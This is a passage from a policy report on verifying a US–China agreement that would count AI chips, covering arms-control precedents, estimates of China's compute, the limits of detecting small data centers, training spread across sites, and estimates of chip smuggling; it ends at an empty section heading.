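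Iraq showed the danger of checking only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the government ran a secret weapons program. In response, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has still often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own work.

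The IAEA's experience also comes mostly from countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognized nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian facilities to open to its inspectors. The closer precedent for an agreement between them is American–Soviet arms control. Harack and colleagues report that each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to verify nuclear weapons agreements until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which also let each side send inspectors onto the other's territory.

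The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, resembles a chip agreement because it covers thousands of private companies with trade secrets. Companies report certain chemicals to a national authority, which passes the figures to an international organization in The Hague. The organization's inspectors visit some of the plants. Importing and exporting countries both report their trade in these chemicals, but their figures often disagree, partly because countries apply the reporting rules differently. Chip registers would have the same problem without shared definitions of an AI chip and its owner.

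Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly check that declared plants are doing what their owners say. They do not try to track every ton of industrial chemicals, most of which manufacturers soon use up. A chip works for years and can be moved to a forbidden project at any time, so a chip agreement would need a running count of chips as well as inspections.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory at short notice, even if the site was never declared. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. A chip agreement could include the same right, but governments might be just as reluctant to use it, since a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing and the accused state might demand an inspection in return.

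### Transparency and security

Inspections can reveal more than inspectors need to know. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. With AI chips, the main worry is location, because an army that depends on AI will not want a rival to know where its chips are.

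How serious the tradeoff is depends on what the rival already knows. Harack and colleagues argue that there is no tradeoff if the rival's intelligence agencies have already found everything an inspection would reveal. Many of the hyperscalers' largest sites come close to this, since their locations and estimated sizes are public. Inspectors might still see something sensitive inside, such as a security system or a new cooling design, but hosts can accompany them and cover equipment unrelated to the count. A secret military cluster is a much harder case.

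Baker and colleagues consider a declaration of chip ownership less sensitive than a declaration of use, because it contains no AI models or code. They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose targets, but suggest that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

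Harack and colleagues propose that governments reveal less by keeping AI data centers away from military equipment, so that inspecting the data centers would not expose the equipment. For armies that insist on secrecy, they suggest research into data centers built inside containers. Inspectors would check the chips and install monitoring equipment, and the army could then move the container to a secret location. A rival could then count the chips without knowing where they were, but engineers would have to ensure that the monitoring equipment could neither reveal the location nor send false reports.

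A cryptographic commitment could protect most of a chip register. This is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data, which fixes the data without revealing it. Harack and colleagues want to use commitments to check what chips are doing, but the method would also suit a count:

1. The United States gives China a separate commitment for each line of its register.
2. China picks 300 lines at random.
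3. The United States reveals those lines, and China checks that they match the commitments.
4. Inspectors visit the sites and look for the 300 chips.

The United States could not change a line after learning which ones China had picked, and China would see only 300 lines. This secrecy would mostly protect small sites. A data center with 1% of the chips would have about a 95% chance of appearing among the 300 lines, so one round of checks would reveal most of the largest sites.

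Protecting secrets is much harder when inspectors also want to know what the chips are doing. Both 2025 reports describe secure computers that both sides could trust to test confidential models and data and release only the result. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data center computing within a few years with a serious effort, though Baker and colleagues are more cautious. A count of declared chips can begin before this technology is ready, using people, paper records and cameras.

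### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026. Their previous official dialogue took place in May 2024, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the September talks would be the first devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

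Later that month, Xi visited Washington. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which have nearly the same wording except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

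Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that the US had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side has explained how this would work.

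These reports mention no arrangement to count chips, exchange registers or inspect data centers, and neither government has publicly offered the other a list of chips to check. Counting chips would not help verify the understanding on military decisions, because the same chips can support a weapon whether or not a human approves its use. The incident channel could be more useful for a future count, since inspectors who found an empty rack would need a quick way to ask the other government about it.

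## State-owned and state-directed compute

Governments own some AI chips and can direct the use of many that belong to companies. The fifth premise, that computing power outside the big commercial clouds is too small or too visible to threaten an agreement, may not hold for these chips. Cloud companies cannot confirm how a weapons laboratory uses its own machines, and secrecy laws may stop them from revealing which of their chips an intelligence agency rents.

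### How governments get computing power

A government can buy chips, help pay for someone else's, tell a private company what to do with its chips, or secretly rent chips from a commercial cloud. These arrangements leave different records:

| Arrangement | Example | Records that survive | What the records may omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The US Energy Department's Frontier supercomputer | Budgets, contracts and suppliers' invoices | Classified work on the machine |
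| State funding | India's subsidies for startups and researchers who rent chips from private providers | Subsidy claims and the provider's accounts | Chips the provider bought for other customers |
| State direction | China's pressure on data centers to use Chinese chips | The company's purchase records | The government's instructions |
| Secret cloud use | Amazon's separate cloud for US intelligence agencies | Amazon's inventory and suppliers' invoices | The customer, and perhaps the site |

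Secret cloud use does little harm to a count of chips, because Amazon could list a chip in its inventory without naming the customer, and the manufacturer would still have a record of the sale. The secrecy would do much more harm to an agreement that limited how chips may be used.

State direction is a bigger problem for counting chips, because a government can give a company new instructions after the inspectors leave. Suppose a company has invoices for 50,000 chips and a ministry tells it to hand the chips over to the army. The invoices would still be accurate, but inspectors would discover the transfer only by going to look for the chips.

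### The shift from governments to companies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 large AI machines. It found that the share of total computing performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%.

Governments kept building larger machines, but the leading company machines grew faster, becoming 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight. The top machine of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025, the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion.

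The real shift may have been even larger, because companies publish less about their machines than governments do. But Pilz and colleagues classify any owner that is a company as private, which would apparently include state-owned companies such as China Mobile, a telecom company, and Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The 80% figure may therefore overstate the share of computing power that is independent of governments.

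These figures are hard to combine with Epoch AI's ownership data. Pilz and colleagues searched for individual machines and included only those with at least 1% of the leading machine's performance at the time. They estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Epoch AI's sales-based figures cover far more of the total but do not separate public owners from private ones. For example, a Chinese state supercomputing center falls in the same category as Alibaba.

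The data from Pilz and colleagues give a rough range for the public share of the world's capacity. If they found public and private machines at the same rate, the share is 15%, as in their dataset. If they found every public machine, it is 1.5–3%, because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the total. They think they covered government machines much better than company ones, which suggests a figure well below 15%. But that estimate covers only machines that governments are willing to disclose, since a search of public sources would miss most secret ones.

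### How much compute China has

The 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers held at the end of 2025 include only legal imports and Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a chip's inclusion in this category does not mean that the government owns it.

A broader estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics. It adds chips from smaller Chinese manufacturers, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

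| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Part of Epoch AI's 1.12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million | Yes |
| Chinese manufacturers | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million | Huawei's chips only |
| Smuggling | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million | No |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

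The two estimates agree where they overlap. Huawei made about 0.70 million of the 0.90 million in the second row, so legal imports and Huawei's chips come to about 1.16 million, close to the other estimate's 1.12 million. Nearly all the difference between 1.12 million and 2.8 million therefore comes from rented chips, smuggled chips and the smaller manufacturers, in that order. The agreement is weak confirmation, since ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI.

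ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, but all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. A companion article worked backward from the computing needed to train and run Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Both methods are very uncertain, so some of that agreement may be luck.

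According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). This equals about 1.6 million H100s if measured at 16-bit precision, not far below ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if measured at 8-bit precision. American officials would need to know which precision Beijing had used before they could decide whether the equivalent of a million H100s was missing from the government's figure.

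Counting in H100-equivalents also understates some of China's capacity. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. These chips equal only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has very fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, may be better than the H100 at running trained models.

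Estimates of China's share of world compute vary for similar reasons. Pilz and colleagues found that China hosted about 15% of the performance in their dataset in March 2025. Epoch AI's ownership data put the share at just over 5%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a third dataset, based on customs records, which suggests that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for known Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers have verified.

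### Whether a few owners hold China's chips

A verification system that relied on five American companies would ideally rely on a similarly short list of Chinese companies. Such a list may be possible, but public evidence about each group of owners is too patchy to establish it.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, China's largest internet companies, have placed large orders for Nvidia's chips, but they do not publish totals. The three state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, report their computing capacity in operations per second, which does not show how many chips they have or what kind.

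Huawei makes chips and keeps some for its own use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show cooling fans turning on the finished buildings, and a local government announcement revealed when another building was nearly ready. A large Chinese site can therefore leave public evidence even if its owner discloses little.

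China's public computing centers included 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Local governments backed many of the intelligent computing centers. Some of the public centers may be small or half empty, but inspectors would have to visit them to find out.

Sales figures are better evidence of who makes China's chips than of who owns them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports estimates from the research firm IDC that suppliers delivered 4 million AI processors in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 812,000 from Huawei. The Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figure of only about 1.5 million H20s sold up to April 2025, when US restrictions stopped the sales. IDC may be counting cheaper processors that ChinaTalk leaves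 out.

This evidence shows that China has several very large owners, but not that they hold a share comparable to the hyperscalers' 71%. Epoch AI wrote in July 2025 that dozens of developers shared the supply of Chinese-made chips. Manufacturing is much more concentrated. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of Chinese-made compute. Huawei's production records would be the most useful single source for counting China's chips, but the Chinese government can easily influence the company.

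The number of owners also matters less in China than in the United States. Even several hundred owners could coordinate a false count if they all answered to the same ministry, although more people would know it was false.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is outside China and is not owned by the Chinese companies that use it. The largest share is in Southeast Asia, particularly in a cluster that ByteDance uses with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added Tencent and Alibaba projects in the region, used tender documents for data centers elsewhere, and then applied a multiplier, which is guesswork, to account for projects that nobody has found. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

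Until recently, the American government had little more information. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping these rentals, which were legal. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips in foreign data centers for large-scale training. The chips need fast connections to each other, but the engineers can be thousands of miles away. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). Some researchers doubt how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centers rules out large-scale training,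 though one of its readers disagreed. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule should make these rentals easier to count. It requires a license above 12 million units of "total processing performance" per data center, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

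Data centers that already rented out more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule has one large gap. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose posts for social media users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). ByteDance owns TikTok, so a large cluster serving TikTok's recommendations abroad could lawfully operate without a license. If ByteDance later used the same chips to train a language model, the data center would need a license, but officials would have to notice the change to enforce this.

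It would be unclear who should declare the Johor cluster under an agreement, because the chips are in Malaysia, Oracle is American, and ByteDance is Chinese. If the operator had to declare them, as would make sense for other shared clusters, Oracle would probably be responsible. Adding ChinaTalk's 2.8 million chips to the American companies' holdings would count some chips twice, because some of the million rented chips in that figure are already in the hyperscalers' totals.

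Rented chips would also be of limited use to China if it broke an agreement, because the owner or the host country could cut off access within hours. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China are therefore a better starting point than 2.8 million for estimating how quickly it could break out.

### National laboratories and classified clusters

The US Energy Department's laboratories had some of the world's largest AI machines until companies overtook them. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was still the largest in June 2023. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had about 38,000 chips, equivalent to 14,600 H100s at 16-bit precision. That capacity is less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

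Computers used for secret work can still have public chip counts. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. Its calculations are secret, but the laboratory has published its specifications, which include about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Foreign governments therefore already know approximately how much computing power it has, although their inspectors would probably never be allowed inside.

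Newer projects are larger. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, Solstice would match about 250,000 H100s. Together, Frontier, El Capitan and Solstice would equal about 1.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a small share but more than enough for a frontier training run.

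Nobody outside government has a reliable count of America's classified clusters. Sales records set a loose upper limit on the number of chips in clusters the government bought for itself, because those chips must be among the ones with no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly guess that about a million chips would remain unexplained after further research, and most of them probably have nothing to do with the military. The limit does not cover clusters that a hyperscaler owns and runs for an agency, since those are already in the hyperscaler's total.

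China's military clusters are harder to limit in this way because they could use Huawei chips, which would not appear in any foreign supplier's records. Pilz and colleagues also suspect that Chinese owners have become more secretive about their large machines.

### Sovereign AI in Europe, the Gulf and India

Many governments want AI data centers on their own territory. These "sovereign AI" projects brought Nvidia about $30 billion in 2025, or 15% of its data center revenue. Companies own most of them, and many of the owners are neoclouds based outside the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

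Company ownership makes chips easier to count, because the owners keep accounts and Nvidia keeps invoices. But the owners are under the jurisdiction of many governments. Nvidia has said that the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Four of these countries are close American allies that would probably cooperate with an inventory. Singapore is a harder case because the Commerce Department's November rule lists it among the countries with a higher risk of diversion.

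Europe also has publicly owned machines. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, was built with European and German public funds and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Pilz and colleagues found only about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the whole European Union in March 2025, against 850,000 in the United States. Their search missed most machines in both places, but incomplete coverage is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

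Planned computing capacity in the Gulf is much larger than what exists so far. One phase of a data center that the Saudi company DataVolt plans at Neom would use 1.5 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which classifies the project as private. If all of that power went to computing equipment as efficient as Stargate Abilene's, the site could hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese buyers had acquired through official channels by the end of 2025. A site that size would be easy to see from space, but it is harder to predict whether the Saudi government would join an agreement between the United States and China and let inspectors in.

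India has mostly subsidized the use of chips instead of buying them. The government said in 2025 that private providers had made about 38,000 chips available to its program. The providers' records should show where these chips are. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 0.2% of the world's AI compute.

For now, the American government has considerable influence over all these projects because they depend on American-designed chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that the government could cut off supplies to any project that threatened its lead. It could also make sales conditional on inspection. This influence would weaken if Huawei or another Chinese company began to export AI chips in large numbers.

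### What a military exemption would do to a count

Armed forces will probably want to keep some of their chips out of any agreement. If these chips were exempt from inspection, the state would still report how many it has but would not let foreigners see them. Exempting them from counting would be far more damaging, because the state would report nothing.

If a country did not report its military chips, they would be part of the gap verifiers found between its chip supply and its declarations. A country with 200,000 unexplained chips could say they were all military, and inspectors would have no way to tell legitimate military computers from a secret training cluster.

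The size of the exemption matters too. If each country could exempt 10% of its chips, China could exempt 180,000 of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about a month. The seven largest American owners hold 15.7 million, and a tenth of that could do the same work in less than four days. China would have good reason to reject such a rule. A fixed limit of 50,000 chips each would treat the two countries more equally, and the run would take either country about four months.

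Nuclear safeguards offer a partial model. A country without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a military submarine, but it must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency how much it has withdrawn. A chip agreement could likewise count military chips in the national total while limiting access to them. No country has yet used the nuclear provision, though Brazil and Australia have begun talks with the agency about doing so.

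Suppliers' records in Taiwan could reveal that the United States had understated how many chips its military has, but they would not cover chips made in China. American negotiators might therefore ask for access to Chinese chip factories in return for accepting any military exemption.

Commercial clouds would need a further rule, because they can switch a chip from a civilian customer to a military one in minutes. The military exemption could cover only chips whose serial numbers a state had registered as military, and the state would have to give notice before adding others. Otherwise a cloud company could exempt all the declared chips in a data center just by reassigning them to military customers.

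## Small, dispersed and smuggled clusters

Smaller cloud companies, laboratories, universities and other owners that Epoch AI's data does not list separately held about 3.36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The fifth premise is that compute outside the big commercial clouds is too small or too visible to matter. Most of these owners have nothing to hide, but the premise could fail for their chips because some clusters are too small for anyone to notice, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips that do not appear in any register.

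### The part of enforcement that fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips into monitored buildings, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They then ask whether each task would still be possible if smaller and smaller clusters became dangerous.

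If smaller clusters became dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor more buildings, at higher cost. They could still keep monitored chips compliant because they would already know where each one was. If cameras and power readings left doubts about what the chips were doing, inspectors could have the building's power cut.

Tracking new chips relies on a few suppliers, including TSMC, the memory makers and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

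Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and there are many more of those to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on the hyperscalers, whose records cover declared chips and new purchases but not chips that someone else is hiding. Research has not filled this gap. In the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, measures for monitoring known chips got more attention than measures for tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

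### How small a site inspectors could find

Large AI data centers stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how this sign weakens as a site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335–1,325 |
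| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower, so an analyst who saw a row of them on such a building would have reason to look more closely. For clusters of about 100 H100s, electricity records are no better than satellite images, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

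Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They could not rule out a state deliberately hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe the effect of concealment as highly uncertain and little studied.

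The 10-megawatt limit is based largely on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very weak evidence, because a program that recognizes half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might work well down to 4 megawatts or start to fail just below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

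Knowing which photograph to check is also harder than recognizing a data center in it. Epoch AI searches news reports and permits, which probably misses many smaller sites. Its researchers warn in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that these sites "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Inspectors could instead have a program scan a whole country, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, they would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

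A limit in megawatts also allows more computing power every year. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data center in Nebraska had about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt in September 2026 and will have about 2,290 by the third quarter of 2028, as Google installs newer chips. At the 2028 density, a 10-megawatt site would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 10,000 is based on the power use of the H100, a 2022 chip, so it understates what such a site could hold a few years from now.

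### Training across separate sites

Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could combine sites too small to find and train larger models than any one of them could alone. In their example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. They argue that even if this cost 30% more than training in one place, a government that had decided to break an agreement could easily afford it.

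The main obstacle to training a model across dispersed sites is communication between them. In one common arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) at 16 bits each, a full set of changes is 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time. Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps cuts this to about 3%, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

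By 2026, large companies could train a model across several of their own data centers. Google trained its first Gemini models this way, using its own fast network to connect the sites. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralized computing, reports that Nvidia now supports this kind of training and has tested it on a model with 340 billion parameters.

Public projects that use slower connections and scattered machines have trained much smaller models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites a public run that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, but suggests the field may be further along than many researchers realize. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a method meant for models of up to 100 billion parameters. It is unclear how widely the sites in a very large run could be spread.

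A cheating state would probably fall between these cases, with a few dozen sites and better connections than the public projects have. Nobody has publicly trained a frontier model that way, but the results so far give no reason to think it impossible. Treaty drafters would need to define clusters carefully, because low-communication training can use links slower than the 25 gigabits per second at which the MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster. The draft's rule on chips that work on the same job would cover such training, but inspectors could apply it only to chips they knew about.

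Splitting a project across many sites also carries a risk for the cheater, because finding any one of them could expose the whole violation. If inspectors had an independent 10% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. With a 2% chance per site, that would fall to 33%. Dispersal therefore helps a cheater only if it makes each site much harder to find, and the sharp drop in detection below 10 megawatts suggests that it might.

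### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Few factories make advanced AI chips, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would concentrate verification on the chips themselves, while still watching data center construction. They give two others:

- **Small clusters are hard to find.** 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could probably hide a cluster of that size if it already had the chips.
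- **Most data centers are irrelevant.** In 2024, more than 80% of the power that data centers used went to work other than AI. If a treaty covered every medium-sized data center, inspectors would waste much of their time, and some would be asking to enter buildings that run a government's classified networks.

No public authority has tracked most existing chips from the factory to their destinations. Koopmanschap and Barten combine tracking new chips with searching for hidden ones. If inspectors could reliably track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began, though that search would still be the hardest part of the work.

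Scher and Thiergart accept that any system would have to locate the older chips, and in 2024 they urged governments to begin early. They suggested watching H100 resales closely throughout 2025 and offering tax incentives to universities and startups that voluntarily consolidated their chips in large data centers.

Growth in sales should reduce older chips' share of computing power. If sales kept growing at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reports and inspectors tracked every new chip from now on, untracked chips would make up 40% of all the computing power ever sold after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. However, the amount of untracked computing power would fall only as chips wore out or inspectors found them. If an agreement stopped chip production on its first day, the untracked share would stay the same.

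### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smuggling to China is the best available evidence of what happens when sellers keep good records but nobody tracks the chips after the sale. Epoch AI's April 2026 study combines two estimates of this smuggling and puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

The first estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI collected allegations from court cases and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and journalists estimate that about 50,000 chips are missing at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Both cases remain unproven.

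Most smuggling presumably goes undetected, so Epoch AI had to guess what share investigators and journalists had uncovered. Its median guess was 25%, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives 1.1 million. The study's median for this method is lower, at 530,000, because it also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The assumed detection rate affects the result most. Epoch AI considered rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and the total at 10% would be eight times the total at 80%.

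The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who avoided vendors.

| Method | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
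| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either of the other two because Epoch AI averaged random draws from them, so errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. Narrowing the range this way is fully justified only if the two methods are independent, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Agreement with earlier estimates is not strong confirmation either, because ChinaTalk's median of about 450,000 builds on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market method from the same work.

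Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price of the servers in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

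Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Exporting countries often record a shipment's next stop, while importing countries often record where the goods were made, so servers that passed through Singapore could appear in one set of figures but not the other. Some of the servers may also have contained no AI chips. If smuggling does explain the gap, the chips are part of the flow that the April study estimated, and adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 would count them twice.

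### How much the paperwork reveals

The Megaspeed case shows that an investigation can move slowly even when the records are good. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found servers with about 86,000 chips. The US Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

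In November 2026, Malaysian officials were still checking whether any of the chips had left the country, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that they had. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, explains why this is hard to establish. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips only since July 2025, and its data centers do not have to disclose who uses their machines. Singapore's authorities complained that the United States had given them little help with their own investigation. An agreement that gave inspectors a few months to find a violation would need much faster cooperation.

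Commercial documents sometimes reveal quantities of chips that satellites cannot. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Chinese financing records listed a rack of the chips as security for a $14 million loan. Each such rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents. C4ADS used Chinese government records to find at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought in about six months.

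The Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which had assembled the equipment that ended up in Shanghai, traced it to a customer in Malaysia but did not know how it had reached China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte's sales records were accurate and its shipment had an export license, but there was no record of the chips after delivery. A treaty register would have to supply that record.

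Physical seizures have been small by comparison. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted AI servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026), about 0.4% of the gap in the customs figures.

### Where smuggled chips belong in the total

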